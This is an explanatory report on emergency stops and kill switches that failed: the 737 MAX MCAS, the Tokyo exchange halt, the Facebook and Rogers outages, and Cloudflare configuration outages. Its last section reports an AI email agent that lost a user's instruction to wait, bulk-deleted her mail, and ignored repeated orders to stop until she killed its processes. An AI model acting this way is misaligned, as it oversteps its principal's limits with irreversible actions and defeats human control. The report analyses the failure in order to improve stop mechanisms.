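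The higher limit removed some built-in protection. At 0.27 degrees a second, the original version would reach its limit and stop by itself after 2.2 seconds, before Boeing expected the pilot to do anything. The later version could run for more than nine seconds. If a pilot took eight seconds to respond, a single activation would have moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees under the first limit and by almost 2.2 degrees under the second.

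In its analysis, Boeing also paid too little attention to what else would be happening in the cockpit. A false angle-of-attack reading could shake the control column and make the instruments disagree, so the crew would have several problems to interpret at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had carried over its assumptions about such sensor failures from earlier aircraft without fully assessing the crew's workload when MCAS was part of the failure.

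### How much to expect of a crew

According to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019), Indonesian investigators found shortcomings in design and certification, airline maintenance problems and pilot errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down in the Ethiopian crash, but objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to reduce thrust. Both points are fair, because more electric trim would have left less for the hand wheel to do, and less thrust would have kept down the speed and so the force needed to turn it.

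The same agency had warned in 2019, however, that Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not account well enough for several alarms going off at once. An airliner's emergency procedure has to work for ordinary crews. Of the three crews that faced this fault, one regained control, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, and two did not. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they cast doubt on a safety case that assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

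After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS, finding gaps in the information from Boeing but no breach of the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took the lack of a breach as evidence of serious gaps in the rules themselves. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote more mildly that complying with every regulation does not necessarily ensure safety.

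### What the redesign restored

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA set up an independent board of specialists to evaluate the new design. Boeing announced changes to the sensors MCAS relied on, how repeatedly it could activate and how strongly it could act. Several of these changes resemble features the tanker already had.

| | KC-46 tanker | MAX as first certified | MAX after the redesign |
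|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One at a time | Both must agree |
| Activation | Once | Again after each correction by the pilot | Once in response to a false reading |
| Strength | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Never more than the column can override |
| Effect of pulling back | Deactivates MCAS | Does not stop MCAS | Can overcome MCAS |

Pilots who pull back on the control column now counter MCAS by force rather than by triggering a switch, so MCAS can still operate in a tight turn. Boeing also revised its manuals to tell pilots about MCAS, and the FAA required simulator training before they could fly the aircraft again.

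A stop that was good enough for a weak function needs a new assessment when the function becomes more powerful. A higher limit, a wider operating range or the loss of a second condition for activation changes what the stop has to do, even if nobody changes the stop itself. The same is true when developers let AI tools do more without approval. Engineers then need to reassess how far the function can go before an ordinary user reacts, whether that user can overpower it, how much damage remains once it is off and whether it can restart. Boeing could have tested all of this for the MAX in a simulator with a realistic hand wheel and a crew that did not know what would happen.

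## Tokyo Stock Exchange 2020 and Facebook 2021: emergency tools that depended on the failed system

Pilots who cut off MCAS on the 737 MAX also lost their thumb switches, because both worked through the same electric motor. Large computer systems can have the same problem where it is much harder to see. On October 1, 2020, staff at the Tokyo Stock Exchange tried to halt trading after a storage device failed, but their halt commands needed files on that device. On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres, and its engineers could not reconnect them remotely because their tools depended on the network that had gone down. Engineers call this a circular dependency, meaning that fixing or stopping a system requires something that works only while the system does, and like a hidden failure, it can go unnoticed for years.

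### A spare that did not take over

The exchange trades shares on arrowhead, a system of several hundred servers built by Fujitsu. Arrowhead keeps fast-changing data in the servers' memory. Ordinary files shared by many servers were on a storage device with two units. If one unit broke, the other was supposed to take over automatically, and the exchange had specified that this failover should finish within 30 seconds.

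Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020) explains why it never started. Four outside directors of the exchange's parent company wrote the report, relying on facts supplied by the exchange, the parent and Fujitsu. Although they sat on the parent's board, they found fault with both the exchange and Fujitsu.

The units checked each other's "heartbeat" every half second, and if one unit's heartbeat stopped, the other took over 15 seconds later. A unit that detected its own failure could also send a "panic" message, which allowed an immediate takeover. The exchange had the "On Panic" setting at False, which, according to the manual, turned off the immediate takeover but left the 15-second one in place.

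The manual correctly described the storage units in the first version of arrowhead, which launched in 2010. The manufacturer, which the directors call Company A, later changed the product so that, with the setting on False, a panic message that arrived before the heartbeat stopped cancelled the 15-second takeover as well. The spare would therefore replace a unit that failed without sending a panic message, but not one that sent one first.

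Company A also changed the factory setting from False to True, expecting ordinary customers to use True. Company A's specification recorded the new factory setting but not the new effect of False, and Fujitsu gave it to the exchange as the manual. Fujitsu's rules required staff to test factory settings on real equipment but to check other settings, which now included False, only against the documents. Fujitsu's engineers kept False from one version of arrowhead to the next because it had never caused a problem. By Fujitsu's account, the product had changed before the second version opened in 2015, so the exchange may have had this fault for five years. Fujitsu received a revised manual in November 2019, the month the third version went live, but nobody corrected the setting.

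At 07:04 on October 1, a memory card in the first unit failed. The unit sent a panic message and its heartbeat stopped. The second unit did not take over, and arrowhead could use neither.

The exchange and Fujitsu had tested the failover before launch by cutting off the heartbeat, and it had worked. They assumed this test also covered a unit breaking down, since the manual described the same result for both. The weekly tests on the Deepwater Horizon had likewise moved the right blades, but not by the route needed in an emergency. The evidence for drift is good here because Fujitsu had confirmed on the original equipment that the takeover worked with the setting at False, and a known product change then disabled it. A test with a panic message would have shown this on any day before the failure.

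Because everyone expected the failover to work, nobody had prepared commands for forcing it. From 08:16, staff tried to cut the first unit's power, order a transfer and block communication between the units. They were preparing to unplug cables when a command worked at 09:26.

### Three commands and one storage device

The market was due to open at 09:00, and orders had been arriving since 08:00 as usual. Staff gave themselves until 08:30 to restore the system, and at 08:36 they announced that they would suspend trading in all stocks. They had three commands for doing so, but none worked, so they used a network control intended for something else.

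| Way of halting | Intended use | Result on October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading suspension, from the supervision screen | Halting stocks after news such as a merger | The screen needed the storage device |
| Market suspension, from the operations screen | Halting all or part of the market after a disaster or system failure | The screen needed the storage device |
| Emergency suspension, run directly by IT staff | Halting trading when the normal command is unavailable | The file listing which stocks to halt was on the storage device |
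| Disconnecting the network | Holding back orders when a particular server fails | Kept new orders out but left trading running inside |

The designers knew the screens might fail, so they built the emergency command to work without them. But they had also put shared files on the storage device wherever possible, to simplify the design and keep data consistent. The directors treated this dependence as a separate failing from the untested failover, and said that an emergency halt should work in any situation. A working failover would have hidden the weakness for longer without fixing it.

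The extra commands added little protection, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each of three halt commands fails independently once in a hundred attempts. All three would then fail together once in a million attempts. But if all three also need a storage device that is down one time in a thousand, the chance that none of them works rises to about one in a thousand. A fourth command that needed the same device would barely change that.

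Even this is optimistic, because people halt a market when something has gone wrong, not at random moments, and the problem may be the storage device itself. If storage trouble causes one in ten of the emergencies that call for a halt, the halt function will be unavailable in at least one in ten of them.

### Why the market stayed closed

At 08:54, shortly before the opening, staff disconnected the load balancer, the device that spread brokers' orders across arrowhead's servers. This kept new orders out, but those that had arrived since 08:00 were already in the system. At 09:00 the servers began matching buyers with sellers, even though the market was officially closed. Data about these trades went out to the public for about a minute before staff cut the data feed too. At 09:11 the exchange announced that the trades were invalid.

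The storage device was working again 26 minutes after the scheduled opening, but the exchange now had two bad options:

- It could reconnect the network and carry on. Arrowhead would then send brokers the confirmations it had been holding, and their computers would treat the cancelled trades as real. The trades had also moved the day's reference prices.
- It could restart arrowhead, which would erase the trades and the orders. But brokers' computers would still list those orders as sent. Normally a broker resends an order only after the exchange has notified it that the old one has expired, and a restart would not produce those notices.

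The exchange preferred a restart and asked brokers whether they could cope with one. Those that said yes were all foreign firms and accounted for no more than about 38% of trading by value, below the 50% threshold in the exchange's contingency plan. The online brokers it consulted, which served many small investors, said no. Nobody had tried reopening the market after a restart, even in a test environment. At 11:45 the exchange announced it would stay closed for the day. Trading resumed normally the next morning.

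The directors concluded that the improvised stop was the direct cause of the lost trading day. It did not cover work already in progress, and it left the market in a state that nobody knew how to restart from. An ordinary suspension would have held the orders until trading resumed.

An earlier, sensible decision had made this worse. During a 2012 failure, the exchange suspended trading in 241 stocks for a morning and refused new orders for them. Brokers asked it to keep accepting orders in future suspensions, because a backlog on their side slowed the restart, and the exchange made this its general policy. Because of that policy, arrowhead was full of orders in 2020 that the only working stop could not hold back. The directors thought it was reasonable to accept orders at 08:00, given what staff knew by then, but they criticised the exchange for having no rules on when to refuse them. They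 also thought arrowhead's slogan, "Never Stop", had encouraged people to treat the usual starting times as absolute.

Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered both the exchange and its parent to improve their operations (*Press Conference by ASO Taro*, 2020). The exchange corrected the setting within days and planned regular drills with brokers, including restarts.

### Facebook loses its network

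Facebook's services went down by themselves, so nobody needed to halt them. But the engineers could no longer send commands to their own machines, and a stop command would have failed too.

A post by Facebook (2021) the following day describes the sequence. The company's data centres communicate over a private backbone of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity, and the command disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Like a pre-trade check on a stock order, the tool could have prevented all of the harm. Communications of the ACM asked for details of the tool, but the company declined to add to its post, so it is impossible to say whether the tool had ever been able to block such a command.

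A safety measure then made the outage worse. Facebook ran its name servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use, in smaller facilities around the world. Each facility announced to the rest of the internet how to reach it. If a facility's name servers lost contact with the data centres, they automatically withdrew this announcement, because the loss suggested a bad network connection. When one facility has a problem, this sends users to a healthy one. On October 4 every facility lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their announcements, and nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

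Facebook's engineers needed those name servers too. In its first post, Facebook (2021) said that the fault had also affected many of the internal tools it used to diagnose problems. Engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network, and the out-of-band network, a separate connection meant for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was also down. Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band network had failed, which is the most important gap in its account. Whatever the reason, the two networks were not independent enough for one to keep working when the other failed. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees lost email, internal messaging and the use of their door badges.

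### The slow way in

The remaining option was to send people to the data centres. Facebook had designed these buildings to be hard to enter and the routers inside to be hard to modify even with physical access, so engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could confirm the fault and restore the backbone. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

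Facebook argued that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That trade-off is reasonable when the machines engineers can't reach are idle. If the machines were deleting records or placing orders, the damage would grow until engineers regained access.

Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. Staff had learned from them how to bring load back gradually, which helped during the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone. When a drill took out one region, engineers could still work from the others, so the drills did not test whether they could manage without their tools.

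The company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, has since made the drills harsher. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting the power to entire regions without taking precautions first. A typical region is 50 to 60 times as large as the units Meta had tested this way before. Meta first tested regions not yet in service and "shadow" copies of working ones, then its smallest live regions, and finally large ones with critical storage and AI workloads.

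### Fourteen hours to find a deleted filter

A better-documented case is an outage at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company. The country's telecommunications regulator published an independent review of it. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) traces the outage to 4:43 a.m. on July 8, 2022, when staff deleted a filter while tidying up some routers' settings. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. Within two minutes of the deletion, the core routers began to crash. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers did not finish restoring it until the next morning.

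The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk formula lowered the rating for earlier successes. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so the change needed no laboratory test or senior approval. Rogers had built into its formula a habit that Dekker had described in organisations, that of judging each step against the last one.

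Rogers engineers managed the routers over a network that ran through the crashed core. The operations centre had no backup link through another company. Most staff used Rogers phones, so the people managing the incident could barely call one another. Almost five hours after the failure began, Rogers was sending SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites. Engineers could not initially read the failed routers' error logs, and they had made several other changes that night that might have been to blame. They concentrated on the core routers rather than the ones flooding them, and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

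The partial failure also put customers in danger, and some callers might have been better off if Rogers' mobile masts had gone down too. The masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network for emergency calls.

Facebook had an out-of-band network that failed when needed, whereas Rogers' management network had always depended on the core. Rogers' drills had not revealed the missing backup links or the staff's dependence on their own phones. After the outage, the company built a physically separate management network, added links through other providers and gave its emergency teams backup phones. The regulator, the CRTC, accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had addressed the cause.

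### How the loops form

A team building an emergency tool needs to check who is using it, find machines by name, store settings and send messages. A large company already has shared services for all of this, run by specialists. Meta (2022) argues that it would be impractical for each team to build its own versions, which would often be worse. So teams use the shared ones, and eventually the login service stores its data in a system that people can repair only after logging in. Each team knows what its own service uses directly, but this loop may pass through four or five others.

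Some dependencies appear without anyone choosing them. At Meta, routine upgrades from Python 2 to Python 3 made recovery tools dependent on obscure services, and new permission checks made some emergency utilities depend on the company's web front end. Engineers also tend to forget about name servers, because they are so reliable that people treat them as part of the local machine. Cached data can hide a missing service for a while, so tools may pass a brief test but fail in a longer outage.

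Stop controls are as vulnerable as other tools to failures in the systems they depend on. Meta's emergency kill switches are settings that a shared system distributes to the company's machines. If that system breaks, the switches may stop working too, so Meta advises preparing another way to deliver emergency settings.

Meta found a flaw in its control software while preparing for its power-cut tests. When a region lost power, the software sent signals telling services to shut down, but the signals also shut down parts of the control software itself, so some services never received them. Meta considered keeping a list of exempt services, but chose the simpler solution of letting the control software ignore power-related shutdown signals.

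*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failure caused by a similar loop. One of Meta's schedulers, the programs that start and stop other programs, relied on a small database. A separate scheduler should have managed that database, but at some point the arrangement had been reversed. When a faulty update made the scheduler stop programs that should have kept running, it also stopped its own database and then broke down. Engineers could not undo the update in the usual way because that required the scheduler, so they used a tool made for starting programs without one. Meta had released the update in stages, so the failure affected only one data centre, and engineers could send users elsewhere.

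Companies other than Meta have these loops too. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, found and removed hundreds of critical risks during a project on dependencies and recovery.

### Crossing out what has failed

A team can look for such loops with a pencil before it builds any special tools:

1. List every step between noticing a problem and the last machine stopping, and write down what each step needs. Include logins, stored files, phones and doors.
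2. Do the same for each thing on the list until nothing new appears.
3. Choose a failure that the stop is meant to handle, and cross out everything it would disable.
4. If the stop needs anything that is now crossed out, build a route around it.
5. Block the crossed-out items for real, in a safe environment, and try the stop.

The following invented example applies the third step to a kill switch in a company's software.

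| Step | Storage down | Name servers down | Main network down |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside phone company delivers the alert | Works | Works | Works |
| An engineer logs in | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The engineer changes a stored setting | Fails | Works | Fails |
| The program reads the new setting | Fails | Works | Fails |

Half of the entries are "works", but the switch fails in every column because it needs every step to work. If four teams each tested one step, each team could report that its step survives at least one of these failures.

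The pencil method misses whatever people have forgotten. Meta's BellJar, a testing tool introduced in 2022, instead starts with an isolated set of machines on which almost everything is unavailable. A team allows back only the services it believes it needs, then tries to start its own. If the attempt fails, the list was incomplete. Teams can repeat the test automatically on each new version of their software, and combining their lists reveals circular dependencies that no single team could see. Meta built BellJar to test recovery, but the same approach can test an emergency stop. In Tokyo, blocking the storage device in a test system and trying the emergency suspension would have been enough to reveal the problem.

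### What a separate channel costs

Separating the emergency controls from a system can be far cheaper than separating the system itself. In *Responses to new RFIs* (2022), a filing to the regulator, Rogers put the cost of physically separating its wireless and internet networks, which carry customers' traffic, at no less than $250 million. Xona Partners treated that separation as a business decision that many large operators make differently, but considered backup access for managing the network mandatory. The Tokyo exchange expected to finish a halt command that bypassed the storage device within two months of the failure.

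Separate emergency channels also deteriorate when idle, as other safety devices do. An emergency account can expire unnoticed, and most of the time the shared login service may well be more reliable. But the emergency channel has to work when the shared service doesn't, and only a test with the shared service off can show whether it will. Engineers also need practice using the emergency tools. Lopreiato and colleagues found that engineers rarely used Meta's recovery tools because major failures were so uncommon, so the company made drills mandatory.

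Security is the hardest objection to answer. An emergency channel that avoids the usual logins and networks gives an intruder another way in, and Facebook had good reason to make its routers hard to change. Xona Partners point out that a separate management network can also be easier to protect, since customers and their applications normally cannot reach it. The risk depends largely on what the channel allows. Facebook's engineers needed broad powers to make repairs, but the Tokyo exchange only needed to halt trading. A channel that can only stop a system is less useful to a thief, although a saboteur could still use it to cause an outage. Cloudflare faced the same trade-off when it began reworking its emergency access in 2025.

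Meta still needs physical access to recover from some failures, despite investing heavily in alternatives. *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) reports that a configuration change in December 2024 caused routing errors in every Meta region. A rollback could not restore the network because the routing was already inconsistent, and recovery required switching equipment off and on inside the data centres. This time, though, staff managed to halt AI training, use a kill switch on software deployments and turn off the automatic repair systems before those systems could do more damage.

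## Cloudflare 2025: a kill switch that caused an outage

A year after Meta's kill switch helped contain a network failure, one at Cloudflare caused an outage. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare engineers used the switch to turn off an internal test tool, and many websites showed errors instead of pages for about 25 minutes. The switch had worked before, and the engineers followed its written procedure.

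Cloudflare's servers, located in hundreds of cities, stand between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. Cloudflare estimates that about a fifth of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). The customers affected that morning accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handled.

### Turning off a test tool

Cloudflare's servers run a proxy, a program that checks every page request against sets of rules. Each rule has a filter, which picks out certain requests, and an action, commonly to block the request, log it or skip other checks. An "execute" action makes the proxy run a second set of rules. Cloudflare's engineers tried out new firewall rules before release by putting them in a test set and adding an "execute" rule to the main set that ran it.

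Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the outage the same day. A serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had become public that week. To catch attacks that exploited it, the firewall had to inspect larger requests, so engineers began gradually raising the amount of each request that the proxy holds in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the change, they noticed that the internal test tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it did not affect customers, so they disabled its "execute" rule with the kill switch.

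The kill switch worked through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which could not roll changes out gradually and sent each one to the whole fleet within seconds. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached every server by 08:48. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 because of automated alerts. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12.

The proxy applied the switch correctly, skipping the "execute" rule and never running the test rules. But once the proxy has worked through a set of rules, a later piece of code collects the results. Whoever wrote that code had assumed that an "execute" rule always executes, so for each one the code looked for a record in which to put the results of the second set. The skipped rule had no such record, so the code failed and the visitor got an error page.

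### Sixteen combinations

Cloudflare's staff had used the kill switch several times to limit the damage from incidents, but never on an "execute" rule. The faulty code had been there for many years, but disabling other kinds of rule could not reveal the fault, because using a stop tests it only for the combinations on which it is used.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, an old one called FL1 and a replacement called FL2, and the error occurred only in FL1. Four common actions, each switched on or off, in two versions of the proxy, make only sixteen cases. A proof test could have sent a request through each of them in an isolated copy of the system. Customers' own settings also mattered, since the outage hit only those who used a standard package of firewall rules, and nobody can test every customer's settings. But engineers can at least list the code that uses whatever a kill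 switch removes and check that the code still works without it.

Nothing suggests that the kill switch had ever worked on "execute" rules in the old proxy, so the failure came from an original gap in the switch rather than from drift. The way engineers used the switch is closer to drift. Cloudflare had built it to disable misbehaving rules quickly, but on December 5 the engineers used it for routine housekeeping, to turn off test rules that were not harming customers.

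Lorin Hochstein, the software engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, is a "huge fan" of kill switches because they give staff more ways to respond when a system behaves unexpectedly. But his post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) also points out that every such feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail.

### Locked out on November 18

Seventeen days earlier, Cloudflare had a longer outage. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its servers used to detect bots, and the file exceeded a limit in the proxy. Most of the disruption lasted about three hours. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the chief executive's account, lists many of the controls that stopped working along with the network. *Code Orange* (Cloudflare, 2025), a repair plan published in December, adds the controls that Cloudflare's own staff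 could not reach.

| Control | Why people could not use it | Who still could |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' dashboard | The login page needed Turnstile, Cloudflare's check for bots, which was down | Anyone already logged in, and programs with an access token |
| Access, which companies use to control logins to their own applications | It relied on the failing proxy | Anyone already logged in |
| Changes to Access settings | They failed or spread very slowly | Nobody reliably |
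| Cloudflare's internal repair tools | Security checks blocked some staff, and some tools depended on systems that were down | Staff with emergency access, then only a handful of people |

The dashboard was mostly working, but customers who had logged out could not get back in to change anything. Engineers restored logins at 13:10 by routing a storage service around the proxy. At 14:40, soon after the main repair, the dashboard became hard to reach again because so many people were trying to log in at once.

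Customers who wanted to stop using Cloudflare during the outage needed the same controls. Krebs on Security reported that many could not leave because they could not reach the dashboard or Cloudflare also ran their name servers. Those who did leave lost Cloudflare's protection against attacks. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security research firm, estimated that several prominent sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours, and advised companies to check whether intruders had got in during that time.

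Cloudflare had already seen similar failures in an outage on June 12, 2025, which Hartman and Desai (2025) describe in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*. Dashboard logins failed partly because Turnstile was down. An emergency override for disconnecting WARP, Cloudflare's software for connecting devices to its network, also failed because it relied on the storage service that had gone down. Some kill switches did work, and staff used them to bypass part of Turnstile's checking so that visitors could still reach websites. While the switches were on, an attacker might have been able to reuse a token meant to work only once.

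The same problem goes back at least to July 2019, when a badly written firewall rule overloaded Cloudflare's servers worldwide for 27 minutes. A safeguard against such rules would have helped, but engineers had mistakenly removed it weeks earlier while reducing the firewall's use of processing power. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, recalls that at 14:02 somebody proposed a "global terminate", which would shut the firewall down everywhere. Staff took five minutes to use it. They logged in through Access, which was down, and few of them had practised the way around it. A security feature had also cancelled the credentials of some staff because they rarely used the control panel. Once somebody gave the command, traffic recovered within two minutes.

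After an earlier outage, Cloudflare planned an emergency way to take the dashboard off its own network. Graham-Cumming wrote that the company believed such an outage would never recur. By 2025 the dashboard could stay up when the network failed, but its login page would go down.

After the November outage, Prince listed "more global kill switches for features" among the remedies. This was sensible because staff had needed to disable one faulty feature quickly, but the next kill switch they used took down part of the network.

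### The price of acting everywhere at once

A kill switch has to reach every server quickly, because the feature it disables keeps doing harm wherever the command hasn't arrived. In 2019, Cloudflare's configuration system delivered 99% of changes to every machine within 2.29 seconds. New software took hours or days, going first to a site that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers and then to a few larger test sites. A change that reaches every machine in two seconds spreads before engineers can notice a fault. Speed also helps with repairs. On December 5, 2025, all traffic was back within a minute of Cloudflare reversing the change.

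Suppose a company sends a stop command to 1% of its servers, to 10% after five minutes and to the rest five minutes later. If the command is faulty and monitoring catches the fault before the second stage, the company loses at most 1% of its traffic for five minutes, equivalent to three seconds of a total outage. Cloudflare lost 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to seven minutes of a total outage.

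If the stop works and the feature it disables is breaking every request, staged delivery leaves 99% of traffic broken for the first five minutes and 90% for the next five. That is equivalent to almost nine and a half minutes of total outage, nearly all of which an instant stop would have avoided.

So the right speed for a kill switch depends on how much harm continues while people wait. When everything is already down, as in 2019, an instant stop can hardly make matters worse. In 2025, the test tool was harming nobody, and turning it off in stages would at most have delayed the security fix. Engineers can also test a kill switch slowly, on one type of rule at a time, and keep the instant route for emergencies.

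In 2019, Cloudflare planned to release firewall rules in stages and keep instant release for active attacks. The December 2025 change disabled an existing rule instead of adding a new one, so Cloudflare may have followed that plan and still allowed existing rules to be disabled instantly. In its repair plan, Cloudflare concluded that instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

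Staging also has drawbacks. Gergely estimates in *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that building it for all configuration could take months, and notes that it slows every later change. When it works, nobody sees the outages it prevented, so it is hard to justify to managers. Gergely thinks small companies are often better off without it.

### Known risks and unfinished repairs

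When the December outage happened, Cloudflare had already begun work that it believed would have helped prevent it. Hochstein thinks people should expect outages to often happen before such work is finished. Even when engineers know exactly what is wrong, a repair takes time, and the system remains at risk until they finish.

Cloudflare had a similar outage in July 2025, when a faulty change made its public DNS service unreachable for 62 minutes. It already had a newer system that could release such changes gradually, but this one went through an older system that applied them worldwide. Surfing Complexity's *Cloudflare and the infinite sadness of migrations* (2025) explains that companies are slow to retire old systems because the teams that must move their software take time from their own work and risk breaking something, while most of the benefit goes to the company as a whole. The pressures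 of cost and workload that Rasmussen describes can evidently delay the repair of a safety margin as well as erode it.

Running two proxies side by side also complicates failures, because the same fault can affect each one differently. In November, customers on the new FL2 proxy got errors, while those on FL1 got only wrong bot scores, which could still cause a site to block real visitors. In December, only FL1 failed. Cloudflare pointed out that FL2 is written in Rust, a programming language whose checks prevent the December mistake, but the code that failed in November was also written in Rust.

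Hochstein also warns against reading too much into two outages so close together, because random events tend to cluster. If twelve independent accidents happen in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 1 in 18,600. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that Cloudflare had become less reliable. But Cloudflare itself traced both outages to the same weakness, its ability to change configuration everywhere at once.

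The repairs then caused another outage. As part of the programme, engineers automated a risky manual job, removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new task was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank and the server returned every block. The task then began deleting blocks that customers were using. Testers had tried the steps a customer would take, but not the task running on its own.

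This time the damage spread slowly. The task removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. At that pace it would have removed them all in a little over three hours. Stopping the task did not restore the deleted blocks, and full recovery took until just over six hours after the trouble began. Engineers had to restore about 300 blocks themselves because a bug had also removed the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Cloudflare was building a system for quickly returning to an earlier state, but it was not yet in use. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that engineers can only accept the risk until the solution is ready.

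After this outage, Cloudflare also planned an automatic stop for changes that spread too fast or too widely. It would not need an engineer to find the cause first, a step that had taken most of the 50 minutes.

### What the repair programme delivered

Cloudflare set itself a deadline of the end of March 2026. Its *Code Orange* (2026), published on May 1, announced that the programme was complete.

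Its main product is Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes in stages, watches for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. It can handle data files like the one that failed in November and control settings like the one engineers changed in December. According to Cloudflare, internal configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the whole network instantly.

The company also changed how its software handles failures. A server that receives a file it cannot read should keep using the last good one. If there is none, it may let traffic through with reduced checks or block it, depending on the service. Neither option is always safe. Letting requests past the broken firewall on December 5 would have kept websites running, but left them unprotected in the same week that Cloudflare was hurrying to block attacks on React. For a service that controls logins, letting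 everyone in could be worse than an outage.

Engineers built emergency ways to log in to 18 key services and gave more people access to them. More than 200 staff practised using them on April 7, 2026. This addresses a weakness from 2019, when a way around the normal login existed but few people had practised using it.

Cloudflare also wrote coding rules that AI reviewers check whenever a programmer proposes a change. The company says these rules would have caught the faults behind both the November and December outages. They should catch similar mistakes in new code, but the December fault was many years old. To catch it, Cloudflare would have had to have the rule when the code was written or check its existing code against the rule later.

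Cloudflare did not say whether a kill switch used in an emergency now rolls out in stages or still goes everywhere at once. If it goes everywhere at once, Snapstone's early stages cannot catch a fault in it, and engineers will have to rely on having already tested the switch on that kind of rule.

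## Email and coding agents in 2026: stop commands that did not stop the work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an AI agent to stop deleting her email, but it carried on, although the program running it had a stop command. Over the rest of the year, the makers of coding agents fixed a series of faults in which an agent missed a stop command or started again after one. Many arose where developers had added useful features, such as background work, timers or automatic recovery from crashes.

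### An instruction lost in a summary

OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers and direct through a messaging app. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini. The account of what happened comes from her own posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also presents it as her report.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the agent program replaces the older part with a summary. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during this step.

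The agent then began deleting mail in bulk. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that she could not get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine, in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

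Two separate things had gone wrong. The first was that her instruction to wait existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and the agent could delete mail the whole time.

The test inbox was too small to expose this weakness. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model can hold 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and each email takes up 400. A test inbox of 50 emails fills a tenth of the space and never triggers compaction. An inbox of 5,000 emails needs two million tokens and about ten compactions. If each summary preserves the instruction 98% of the time, the instruction has about an 82% chance of surviving all ten. With any similar figures, a hundred successful trials on small inboxes would not show whether the instruction survives in a large one.

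A more reliable restriction would sit outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it. Examples include a credential that lets the agent read mail but not delete it, or an approval prompt that the agent program enforces. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction and would not do so again. Unless OpenClaw saved that promise somewhere more permanent, a later compaction could drop it too.

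### A stop that had to match exactly

The second failure involved the stop command. A user could stop OpenClaw's agent from a phone by sending a message that consisted only of "/stop" or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt). The program checked for these before passing a message to the model, and if it found one, it ended the run without involving the model. Capitalization didn't matter, so "STOP" alone should have worked. None of Yue's messages matches the old list, which appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident. If her copy used this list, the program treated her orders to stop as ordinary conversation.

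According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, an ordinary message now "steers" the active run by default, which means the program gives the message to the model at the next opportunity. Until then, any command the agent has started keeps running. If that command is a loop that empties an inbox, the next opportunity may not come until the inbox is empty. Even then, the model has to interpret the message as an order to stop and obey it.

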